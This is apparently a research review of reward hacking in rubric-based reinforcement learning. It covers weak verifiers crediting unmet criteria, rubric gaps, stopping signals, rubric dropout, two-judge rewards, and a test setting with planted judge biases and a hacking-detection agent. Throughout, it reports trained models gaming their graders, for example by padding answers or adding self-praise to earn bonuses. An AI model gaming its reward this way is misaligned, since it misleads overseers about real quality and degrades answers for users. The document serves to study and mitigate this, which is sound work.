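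Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for cooling it under running water, 3 for covering it loosely with clean film and 2 for seeing a doctor if it is large. One of four answers meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, another meets the first two and scores 0.8, and the other two meet only the first and score 0.5. The average is 0.7, so training makes the two lowest-scoring answers less likely. Now suppose one of those two also includes the advice "keep it covered", without mentioning clean film, and the verifier wrongly gives it the 3 points for covering the burn. Its score rises to 0.8 and the average to 0.775, so training now makes that answer more likely.

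Comparing answers within a group also makes hard questions riskier. When few answers receive any reward, a trick that the checker accepts scores well above the rest of the group, so training reinforces it more strongly. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

### One verifier for training, three judges for evaluation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such rewards reflect real improvement. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from a single verifier, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the trained model's answers against the same rubrics.

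Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected, with higher-weighted criteria counting more.

| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
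| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini's medical figure again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, especially since GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both verifiers and may share some of their errors. But the rise may overstate how much the model learned to exploit the verifier. As real improvements run out, accidental changes in the verifier's verdicts make up a larger share of new credits, even if the model learns no new ways to exploit the verifier.

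HealthBench provides a better test, because physicians wrote its criteria and the model had not trained on them. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier during training, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weaker verifier was still better than no training by this measure, but continuing past step 200 lost about a fifth of the gain.

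The panel can also be wrong. Its members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100 when compared with about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so where it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored only three to seven points below the panel. This test used ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, and the small gap did little to predict what happened in training.

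OpenAI models classified the wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as explaining two items when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single checks could help with partly met criteria, the largest group.

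### A rubric that leaves out what matters

All the mistakes so far are *verifier failures*, in which the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a *rubric failure*, the verifier applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, the answer earns full marks.

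A stronger verifier can't correct this, because full marks are the right result under that rubric. Nine perfectly accurate, independent verifiers would all award them. Independence helps when judges misapply a criterion in different ways, but this rubric lacks the relevant criterion.

To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the same model before training, once using the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons had a clear majority on 432 questions. Of these, the judges preferred the trained model on 86% with the rubric and the untrained model on 82% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

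| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics rewarded this kind of change. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain format, and under 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers became nearly three times as long. Longer answers made more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria had nearly the same proportion of false claims as those that met fewer.

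However, the judges without the rubric had a prompt that listed the five qualities in the table and told them to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. This would have counted against the trained model. No human compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the preference for the untrained model was much weaker, at 57% of 718 clear decisions. A preference for the untrained model is plausible, but its strength depends on how much a reader minds length.

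A better verifier still reduced the damage. On the medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B. Reducing the remaining loss requires a better rubric.

Yang and colleagues try to find a rubric's gaps before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, and a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw. The cycle repeats up to seven times. The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from a benchmark that specified which was better. The revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. When a model only described possible flaws, without writing the bad answers, the resulting rubrics reached 71.7%.

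Training with the revised rubrics helped Qwen2.5-3B more than the stronger Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate against a standard opponent, adjusted for answer length, was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the rubrics written in one go, and 24.3% with the revised ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged these contests, so the win rates reflect another model's judgments.

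### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that doesn't require a judge. They called it the *self-internalization gap*.

They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to those same answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it. If these are −1.0 and −0.6, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the first figure to −0.8, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the model has become more likely to write what the rubric asks for without being shown it. When the gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping.

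In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training verifier's scores peaked at or near the end of every run. Using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit, though. Across three model sizes on the medical questions, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak.

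The gap can't reveal a rubric failure, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, whether the rubric is good or bad. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking up to the final checkpoint, yet judges without the rubric rated that checkpoint below the untrained model.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if meeting it earns a reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria each time the model practised a question. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

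GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Both models graded answers to new questions using the test sets' own rubrics. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria hidden | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
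| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science, the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored ten points higher than the late average of the run with half the criteria hidden. Stopping early may therefore help more than dropout if a stronger judge can check the model occasionally. With 60% of the medical criteria hidden, the late average was 27.7%, lower than without dropout, possibly because too little of the rubric remained.

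Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which raised Claude's late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons.

Most settings had only one training run, and results varied where there were more. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.2% on the medical questions without dropout, and 26.2% and 23.1% in two runs with half the criteria hidden at random. Grouping scored 2.8 points higher when comparing the later run of each method, but 1.1 points lower in the earlier runs. The medical gains could therefore be noise, while the six- to seven-point gains on science are less likely to be. In both subjects, hiding criteria can't make up for ones missing from the rubric.

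### Two judges as the reward

A panel can also supply the reward. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called RaRE, in which two judges each read the rubric and rate the whole answer from 1 to 5. RaRE uses the probability-weighted ratings described earlier and gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are spread over several ratings.

Each judge's average rating is weighted by 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5, and the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.7. If the two averages differ by more than 1.2 points, the answer receives the average reward of the other answers in its group, so it has no direct effect on training.

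Ignoring these disputed answers mattered more than combining the ratings. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training. Because GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main evaluator, they also had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same answers.

| Source of the reward | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
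| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Both, ignoring disputed answers | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Without this filter, the two judges together scored 33.0%, slightly worse than either alone. A plain average of DeepSeek and Gemini ratings also did worse than DeepSeek alone. GPT-4o-mini rated the model it had trained three points higher than GLM did, as expected if the model had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

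In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to over 99% of the disputed answers. The filter therefore seems to work mainly by removing answers that a lenient judge overrates. It does not remove answers that both judges overrate, and models from different families share many errors.

The HealthBench gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. On half of the questions, the filter scored 36.5% with its limit at 1.2 points but only 23.5% with the limit at 1.0, which is below the untrained model. Such a small change should hardly matter, so results may vary widely between training runs. Only GPQA, a test of science questions, had an official answer key, and the researchers trained each version five times for it. RaRE averaged 41.2% and the best single judge averaged 40.6%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

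### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has or when the model began to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a test setting with a known flaw planted in it. One judge marks the answer against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. CHERRL records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the model starts earning the bonus without improving its rubric score.

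They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In both sets, the model learned to exploit a bias sooner if the feature already tended to occur in good answers, and self-praise took longest. Hacking also did lasting damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and 36.1% after learning to praise itself.

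The researchers then built an AI agent to find the starting point from training logs. It had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the bonus. It could compare early answers with late ones and write programs to count recurring features. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same underlying model. A simpler monitor, which examined a few answers from one checkpoint at a time, failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs.

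The planted bias gives this test a more reliable ground truth than a panel of judges would, although the rubric scores still came from a model, Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers determined when hacking began from the growth of the bonus and from text patterns that identify the planted feature. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features are also easier to count than the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as answers that only half meet a criterion.
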